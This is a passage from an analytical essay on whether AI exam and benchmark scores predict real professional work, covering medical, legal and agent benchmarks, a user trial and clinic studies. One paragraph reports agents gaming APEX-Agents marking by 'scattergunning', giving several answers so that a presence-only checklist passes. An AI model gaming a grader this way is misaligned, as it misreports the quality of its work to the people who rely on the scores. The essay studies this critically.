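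Puzzles test more directly whether a model has grasped a rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 tasks built around concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". In each task, a model saw three pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after a change, and had to work out the rule and apply it to ten new grids. The study tested open models rather than the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the new grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the tasks.

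If a model worked out each rule either fully or not at all, and never made slips, these two figures would be the same. If it had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The models fall between these extremes, so they seem to have worked out some rules fully and others only in part. Some failures may also be slips in drawing large grids, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

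Mondorf and colleagues also found that tasks clustered in the models' internal representations mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, rather than by concepts like "inside and outside". This suggests that the models do form general ideas, but not always the ones the test's designers had in mind.

### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

If an exam measured the same ability in people and models, the questions people find hardest should usually be hardest for models too. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 839 items from the January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The study used GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. The best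 of these 12 configurations got 94.8% of the items right.

For each of the 828 items with complete data, the researchers compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 model configurations that did. On average, 62.5% of the candidates and 93.2% of the configurations answered an item correctly. The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45).

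A weak correlation was likely in any case, because all 12 configurations got 81% of the items right, leaving little variation to compare. To allow for this ceiling, the researchers simulated models that found the same items hard as people did but had a fixed advantage on all of them:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = ln(h / (1 − h)) + Δ

Here h is the share of people who get an item right, m is the expected share of models that do, and Δ is the models' advantage, which the researchers set so that the models' average expected score matched their real average. The formula assumes that the models' odds of a right answer are the same multiple of people's odds on every item. If the multiple were 20, models would be expected to score 95% on an item that half of people got right and 83% on one that a fifth got right.

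| | Simulation of one shared scale | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between human and model difficulty | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Items that most people got wrong and every configuration got right | 51 | 147 |

The actual correlation was lower than in any of the 2,000 simulations, so the models did not perform like human candidates who were stronger by the same amount on every question.

Some of the gap may have ordinary causes. The 12 configurations come from only four AI models, so many of their mistakes probably overlap, whereas a standard statistical model of this kind treats answers as independent once the item's difficulty is fixed. Overlapping mistakes would increase the number of items that every configuration got right and weaken the correlation. The AI models also answered the nursing and pharmacy questions about images without seeing the images. This affected only 24 items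 in the comparison, but the models made so few mistakes elsewhere that these could matter. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they stress that other statistical models with a single scale of ability might still fit the data.

The result also does not show that the models lack understanding. A question about a rarely used drug may be hard for people because few of them remember the drug, and easy for a model that has read about it many times. Two groups of students who took different courses could differ in a similar way without either group understanding less. The study does undermine the practice of interpreting a model's score as if a person had earned it. A person who answers the hardest questions correctly has probably mastered the easier material too, but this inference is less secure for a model that finds different questions hard.

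The models' wrong answers looked more human. When a configuration made a mistake, it chose the most popular wrong option among human candidates 63.7% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. If the models had chosen wrong options in the same proportions as people did, the figure would have been 64.9%. This does not prove that the models shared people's misconceptions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but it also does not support the idea that models' mistakes on these exams follow a pattern of their own. However, an exam with three wrong options per question can detect such patterns only crudely, and the mistakes in the potemkin study appeared on other kinds of tasks.

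*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of questions from easiest to hardest can be much the same for models as for people, but that the match varies widely between subjects and tests. Models are poor at predicting which questions people will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), their estimates had an average correlation of about 0.41 with the real difficulty of SAT maths questions but only 0.13 for USMLE questions, and GPT-5 did worse overall than the older GPT-4.1. Finding out which medical questions are hard for a model therefore requires testing the model, because neither human results nor the model's own estimates are a reliable guide.

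## Tests of AI models on professional work

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested models on samples of professional work, such as reviewing a contract or building a spreadsheet. These tests bear directly on the last step in Kane's chain, from competence to performance at work. They often set a stricter standard than an exam. A bar candidate can get about a third of the multiple-choice questions wrong and still pass, but a valuation with one wrong figure may be useless to a client.

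### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from real examples of their work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product. A task would take an expert seven hours on average. A poster on *GDPval* at the 2026 ICLR conference shows a typical task, in which a concierge at a Hawaii golf club must turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded guide to managing reservations.

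For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human expert's, with both unlabeled. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in September 2025, when graders preferred its work or judged the two equally good in 47.6% of comparisons. According to the ICLR poster, the best model by then had reached about 74%.

Counting ties in the model's favour makes 50% a slightly easy target. If a model and the experts are equally good, the model's share of wins and ties is:

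(1 + t) / 2

Here t is the share of comparisons that graders call a tie. If t is 20%, a model as good as the human wins or ties 60% of comparisons. A score of 74% is above that, but it still means graders preferred the human's work about a quarter of the time.

Each comparison took more than an hour on average, but two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Graders may also sometimes have guessed which product came from a model, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

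A win rate also doesn't show how serious the losses are, because an ugly slide and a dangerous error each count as one loss. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't fully follow instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it, among other things, to check its work thoroughly, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of its losses therefore came from carelessness rather than a lack of ability.

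GDPval leaves out a large part of most jobs. Each task states precisely what the expert wants and supplies the context, so the model doesn't have to work out the assignment. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. The tasks also exclude conversations with other people, specialised in-house software and work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. A lawyer whose client doesn't know which facts matter has to question the client and work out what is needed before drafting anything.

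Scores have continued to rise. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks, but did not explain who graded the work or whether the figure counts both wins and ties. The same model scored 75.8% on an extended version with new tasks written by Mercor's experts. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have improved on the public ones through training on similar material.

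### Agents on whole assignments

Three other tests give agents a computer, a set of files and an assignment. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses past projects collected from more than 250 experts in 55 fields. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses paid freelance jobs. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), professionals acted out client projects for 5 to 10 days and then wrote tasks that used the resulting files.

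| | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 150 public tasks, from a pool of 1,490 | 240 projects | 480 tasks |
| Time a professional needs | Often days or weeks | 11.5 hours (median) | 1 to 2 hours |
| Grader | Mostly a program that checks the work against a hidden reference | Three people, by majority vote | An AI model with an expert's checklist |
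| Standard for success | Full marks | At least as good as the professional's work | Every item on the checklist |
| Best score in the original study | 24.0% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Later best score | 47.5% (revised tasks) | 15.8% | 68.6% (revised tasks) |

In the study of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 performed best when run in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. On the 38 hardest tasks, the average pass rate was below 1%, and no agent passed more than one task (2.6%). On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 15.8% on the hardest tasks (six of 38) and 38.2% overall. The 47.5% in the table is GPT-6.2 Astra's score on a later version with 122 tasks, so an unknown part of the rise is due to the change in version.

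Sun and colleagues also examined why one agent, Claude Opus 4.7, failed. In about three quarters of its failures, it misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach, and they concluded that it mainly lacked specialised knowledge. Agents often wrote a quick script when the job required professional software. Knowing how people in a field do a job seems to differ from the knowledge that exams test, which the leading models rarely lack.

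The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a market test because its graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 45.6% of early failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. The projects are mostly in fields such as design, video, architecture and data analysis, and they exclude direct contact with clients, so they provide little evidence about law or medicine.

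The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than a year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rise reflects better tools as well as better models, since the newer agents' tools included more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft.

APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. A project has 166 files on average, along with email, chat and spreadsheets. One of the simpler tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in a valuation model and earnings in a separate financial statement. Other experts completed 96 of the tasks to check that they were fair and feasible, but the study gives no human pass rate to compare with the agents' 24.0%. Sun and colleagues don't give one either. A second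 expert might also fail some tasks under such strict marking.

Agents later exploited the marking by giving several answers to questions that have only one, which *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls "scattergunning". The marking checklist covered only whether the right answer was present, so extra answers improved the chance of passing. A banker who sent a client three valuations to choose from would not have done the job. The revised test gives such answers no credit and specifies the tasks more clearly. The clearer tasks raised scores, so the 68.6% that Claude Fable 5.1 achieved in September 2026 isn't comparable with the 24.0% in January.

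The new version also tests part of the ability that GDPval leaves out. Details of what a client or manager wants are often in old emails or chat messages, and agents are told to look there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its attempts. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15%, but did much better when they did. But the information agents need is always somewhere in the files, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would ask a person for missing information.

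By November 2026, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% on APEX-Agents. That score may include credit for partly correct work, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes its main measure as the average share of checklist items met.

### Compounding errors

An exam adds up marks, so one mistake costs one mark. In an assignment where every step has to be right, one mistake can spoil the whole product. If a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

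P(success) = pⁿ

| Accuracy on each question or step | Average mark on a 50-question exam | Chance of getting all 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

An improvement from 98% to 99% would be hard to detect on an exam, but it raises the chance of completing the assignment from 36% to 61%. This helps explain why models with similar exam scores can perform so differently at work, and why work scores can rise quickly when exam scores have almost no room to improve.

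Real agents don't fit the formula exactly because they can notice and correct mistakes. An agent that fixed half of its errors would raise its accuracy from 98% to 99%. Comparing partial credit with full completion shows the effect of the strict standard more directly. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available marks but completed only 45.9% of the tasks.

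Random slips also can't explain most of the failures on the original APEX-Agents. Gemini 3 Flash tried each task eight times and passed 24.0% of its attempts. If it had been equally likely to pass each task, it would have passed 89% of tasks at least once and almost none all eight times. Instead, it passed 36.7% at least once and 13.4% every time. About five sixths of its failed attempts were on tasks it never passed. More attempts would not have helped much with these, so the agent probably lacked something they required.

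How long a job takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall on jobs that take people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This doesn't rule out compounding errors, because the short and long jobs also differed in kind. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) points out that few tests of agents vary task length in a controlled way.

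### Diagnosis when the facts are not supplied

A medical exam question usually states the symptoms and test results that a candidate needs. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which had to obtain this information itself. Both the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before they gave a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

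| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials for the hard cases, but the comparison still puts them at a disadvantage, because a generalist would normally refer many patients with such unusual illnesses to a specialist. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, so the system's 33-percentage-point lead on them is better evidence that it could help with common work.

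These results weaken the objection that models succeed only when someone else has selected the relevant facts. But a simulated case has no patient to examine, and it may give clearer answers than a frightened or confused person would. This matters because Shen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis after a patient denied drinking. Besides diagnosis, a doctor's work includes agreeing on a treatment and checking whether it succeeds.

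### The same models on exams and at work

Three models have been tested on both the CFA exams and the original investment banking tasks in APEX-Agents. The exam scores below come from Patel and colleagues, and the task scores come from Vidgen and colleagues.

| Model | CFA Level I | CFA Level II | CFA Level III, written | Banking tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 18.8% |
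| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 71.8% | 27.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 17.0% |

All three models passed every level of the exams, but none completed more than 28% of the banking tasks. GPT-5 scored lowest on the written exam but highest on the banking tasks. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and each banking score has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The CFA programme also trains people mainly to analyse and manage investments, while banking analysts spend much of their time building financial models for deals, so people would probably show some of the same mismatch between exam and task results.

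Results in law are similar. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question on the April 2025 LSAT correctly but completed only 8.0% of the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the same LSAT and completed 15.3% of the tasks. The LSAT is an admission test and is not meant to certify lawyers, but these results show that even a perfect score on a test of reading and reasoning does not guarantee useful legal work.

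Scores also vary widely between tests of work in the same field, so a single figure for how much of a profession's work a model can do would mean little. Mercor reports that in late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers. The same model scored 46.0% on a different test of legal work by Snorkel AI. In finance, the best score on Mercor's accounting test was 71.5%, while the best agent on a test of building financial models, which Snorkel AI also lists, completed 15.8% of the tasks.

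Across a wide range of models, exam scores predict work scores to some extent, as *LegalScope* found for Chinese law. In medicine, Mercor reports scores for three OpenAI models on both multiple-choice questions and tasks that clinicians might give an assistant. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.8% on the questions and 64.5% on the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 85.7% and 64.4%, and GPT-6 Sol 81.3% and 61.4%. The models rank in the same order on both, but three models from one developer are weak evidence about models in general.

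A correlation between exam scores and work scores would not be enough to establish construct validity. Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests can rise together. If exam scores and work scores each had a correlation of 0.8 with a model's general strength, and had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A bar exam that measured legal competence should predict performance on legal work better than a medical or mathematics exam does, and should also help to predict it among models of similar general strength. Researchers can test such predictions, which form a simple nomological network, by giving the same models several exams and several kinds of work.

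Leading models may perform differently at work because of habits that exams don't measure. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (96.2% and 94.9% on Mercor's list). But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have stopped checking or improving its work too soon, although the comparison doesn't prove this.

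### Ranking models and certifying one

A test can rank models correctly and still give a false idea of how good they are. The Center for AI Safety found this when it built an AI judge to replace the human graders on the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge to match the graders' overall pass rate for four older models, then used it on two new ones.

| Model | Work accepted by human graders | Work accepted by the AI judge |
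|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge and human judges ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the AI judge accepted two to three times as much of the new models' work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to discover this, and AI judges are still poor at using such software.

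Some scores provide only a ranking by design. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another on GDPval tasks and converts the results to Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated D points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1866 on a scale that the company fixes by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. The 266-point gap implies that Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of their comparisons, but it doesn't show whether either model's work is as good as an expert's. The ratings are also too close to rank the top three models reliably, since the next two have 1857 and 1856, with margins of error of more than 20 points either way.

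A firm that has already decided to use a model can use a ranking to choose one if the ranked models were tested on tasks like its own. Certifying a model for unsupervised work requires an absolute standard, an estimate of how often the model falls short, and knowledge of how much harm its failures would cause. Reliability over repeated attempts matters more for such work than the best attempt. In Bennett and colleagues' revised test, the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all four attempts on only 56.3% of the tasks.

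A perfect score on one run of the revised APEX-Agents, which has 240 tasks, would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 80. A model that fails 1.2% of the time would complete all 240 tasks in about 5% of runs, since 0.988²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test. Whether such a failure rate is acceptable depends on the work, because an error in a slide is easier to correct than an error in a prescription.

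## Trials and field records of people working with the models

An exam gives a model a complete question and marks its answer. A person who consults a model has to supply the facts, read the reply and decide what to believe, and the right answer can get lost at any of these points. The model's knowledge and the user's result are therefore different quantities. For someone asking about their symptoms, the user's result is:

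P(user is right) = m × k + (1 − m) × g

Here m is the share of conversations in which the model mentions the right condition, and k is the share of those in which the user keeps it. The last term covers the remaining conversations, where g is the share of users who identify the condition without the model's help. An exam score is evidence about m at most, and only if users describe their symptoms as fully as an exam question does.

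### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both quantities for the same models in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Their trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

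The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the AI users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a success rate of no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right care. About 43% of participants' choices were right, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing.

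Some of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it is less likely to explain why that group did better than the AI users.

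The participants were also not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or panic and describe it worse. The scenarios mostly involved common conditions, which are easy to look up, so a model might be more useful for rare ones.

### How the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model replied and how much afterwards.

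| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation | User named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when it was given the full scenario. Users then named a relevant condition in their answers at least 31 points less often than GPT-4o had suggested one. Even if every user who answered correctly got the condition from the model, users kept a relevant suggestion only about half the time.

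The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any other symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

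Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency, but this detail could explain it. A doctor would have asked the first person how quickly the headache came on. Exam questions do not test this ability to ask for missing details.

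Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally named, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Some of the advice also gave users reason to doubt it. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

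### Whether exam questions could have predicted the results

Bean and colleagues also checked whether each model's score on licensing-exam questions predicted how well its users did. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 pairs of scores to compare. The model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy in choosing the level of care in 26 pairs, and higher than their accuracy in identifying conditions in all 30. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

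The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the gap in accuracy. Only six exam questions matched the tinnitus scenario, and ten matched the one about bleeding around the brain. On six questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is enough noise to hide a moderate correlation. The comparison is also mainly between medical topics, and three models are too few to show whether a model with a better exam score gives its users better results.

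Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, its results were only weakly related to people's results in choosing the level of care, and unrelated in naming conditions. This is a reason for caution about results from simulated cases, including MAI-DxO's.

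### Whether newer models would do better

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users would necessarily benefit. The figures in the table partly support this doubt, because they suggest that better medical knowledge alone could hardly have helped. If GPT-4o had named a relevant condition in every scenario instead of in 94.7% of them, and nothing else had changed, its users' success rate would have risen by no more than two percentage points. A model that asked about missing symptoms and explained which of its suggestions was most likely could have helped users a great deal, and newer models may be better at both.

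In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases, without users. Each version had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The reasoning model o1-mini was the most accurate, at 74%. The researchers saw no overall improvement in newer versions, although reasoning models such as o4-mini were better at recognising when people could look after themselves. Scores on medical exams rose over the same period. These tests also supplied all the facts, so they can't show whether newer models are better at getting them from a user.

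There is little research on real use. A scoping review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care. Most of their evidence was what people said about chatbots or intended to do, rather than what they did. The Oxford result is therefore good evidence about models from 2024, but whether it applies to current ones is an open question that repeating the trial could answer.

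### Doctors using GPT-4

An early trial suggested that access to a model does little to improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though doctors should be better than the public at deciding which facts matter. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources had 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Bean and colleagues present their trial as extending this finding to the general public.

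The benefit of GPT-4 evidently depends on the task. Goh's group got a better result in 2025, when they tested 92 doctors on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from extra thought.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

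Written cases still provide the facts and involve no real patient. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a model with real patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then introduced a version, based on GPT-4o, that automatically checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician can ignore, and red for a warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

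*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians checked a sample of the written records for errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at Penda, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

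*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a different design at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and then revised it after feedback from a model. A physician also examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The ratings cover 491 patients, because a software error had fixed the order of the plans for the others. Academic doctors who had never met the patients reviewed some of the written notes.

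| Study | Source of the judgement | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Physicians reading records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Experts reading records | 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis, 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan |
| Agweyu and colleagues | What happened to patients | No significant change in treatment failure |
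| Abaluck and colleagues | Academic doctors reading notes | Better plans |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Physicians who had examined the patients | Little or no improvement |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Laboratory tests | Fewer unnecessary malaria tests, more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia |

The AI help looked good to people who read the records, but much less so to people who had seen the patients. One likely reason is that if a health worker never asks about a symptom, it does not appear in the note, and neither the model nor a reviewer can tell that it is missing. The revised plan then fits the note better without fitting the patient better. Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded. Its feedback improved but closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians',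 so missing facts were only part of the problem.

The health workers also did little to filter the advice. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians may have ignored too much of the advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified only 28.4% of the time.

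The Kenyan trial leaves open whether the tool affected patients' outcomes. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the results are consistent with anything from a valuable benefit to a small harm. Agweyu and colleagues report that reliably detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospital admission could take more than 100,000 patients.

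Individual patients may have benefited even if the average barely changed. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri describes a boy she would have sent home if the tool had not warned her. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment. The tool added about $0.04 per patient in costs, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

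### Law students using AI

Trials of legal work give clearer evidence that newer tools can help. In the 2025 paper *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or without AI. An earlier trial involving Schwarcz had found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. In the new trial, both tools also improved quality, and productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% depending on the task and tool.

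The students did tasks that someone else had defined, and nobody acted on their work, so the trial is weaker evidence about practice than the Kenyan one. But it weakens any general claim that people cannot use a model's ability to get better results. One drawback was that students using o1-preview produced some hallucinations, meaning false material that a model presents as fact. Those using Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, produced about as many as students without AI.

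### Invented citations in court

Models sometimes invent court decisions, and the most visible failures of AI in legal practice have come from lawyers citing these hallucinations to judges. The bar exam barely tests whether a model invents cases, because its multiple-choice questions require no citations and its practical tasks supply the sources.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, as well as some in which AI use was only alleged.

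Many of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, including 885 from people representing themselves and 587 from lawyers. The database does not identify the AI tool in about four fifths of the lawyers' cases, so nobody can compare the errors in those cases with the tool's exam score. The tools it does identify in lawyers' cases include ChatGPT and products made for lawyers.

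An October 2026 ruling shows that it can be hard to establish where an error came from. The High Court in London was considering a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to continue prosecuting a child. As Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the mistake did not affect the outcome. They did not say how the false citation arose. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

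### Why these records cannot give an error rate

An error rate needs the number of filings that people prepared with AI, and nobody knows that number. The size of the database depends on three unknown quantities:

entries = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share of those that reach the database

Very different situations can produce the same count, as these invented figures show.

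| Filings prepared with AI | Share with invented material | Share of those that reach the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 |

An invented citation reaches the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Missing cases also affect comparisons between groups. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected UK cases reached 100 entries in October 2026. About 64% involved people without a lawyer, but Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that this does not establish who makes more errors. Judges and opposing lawyers may check the filings of unrepresented people more closely.

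The trend is also uncertain. Robert gives Charlotin's count as 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. He may be right, but cases can enter the database late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. If decisions from recent months are also slow to arrive, part of the decline will disappear. Lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully, which would reduce the count even if models invented as many citations as before.

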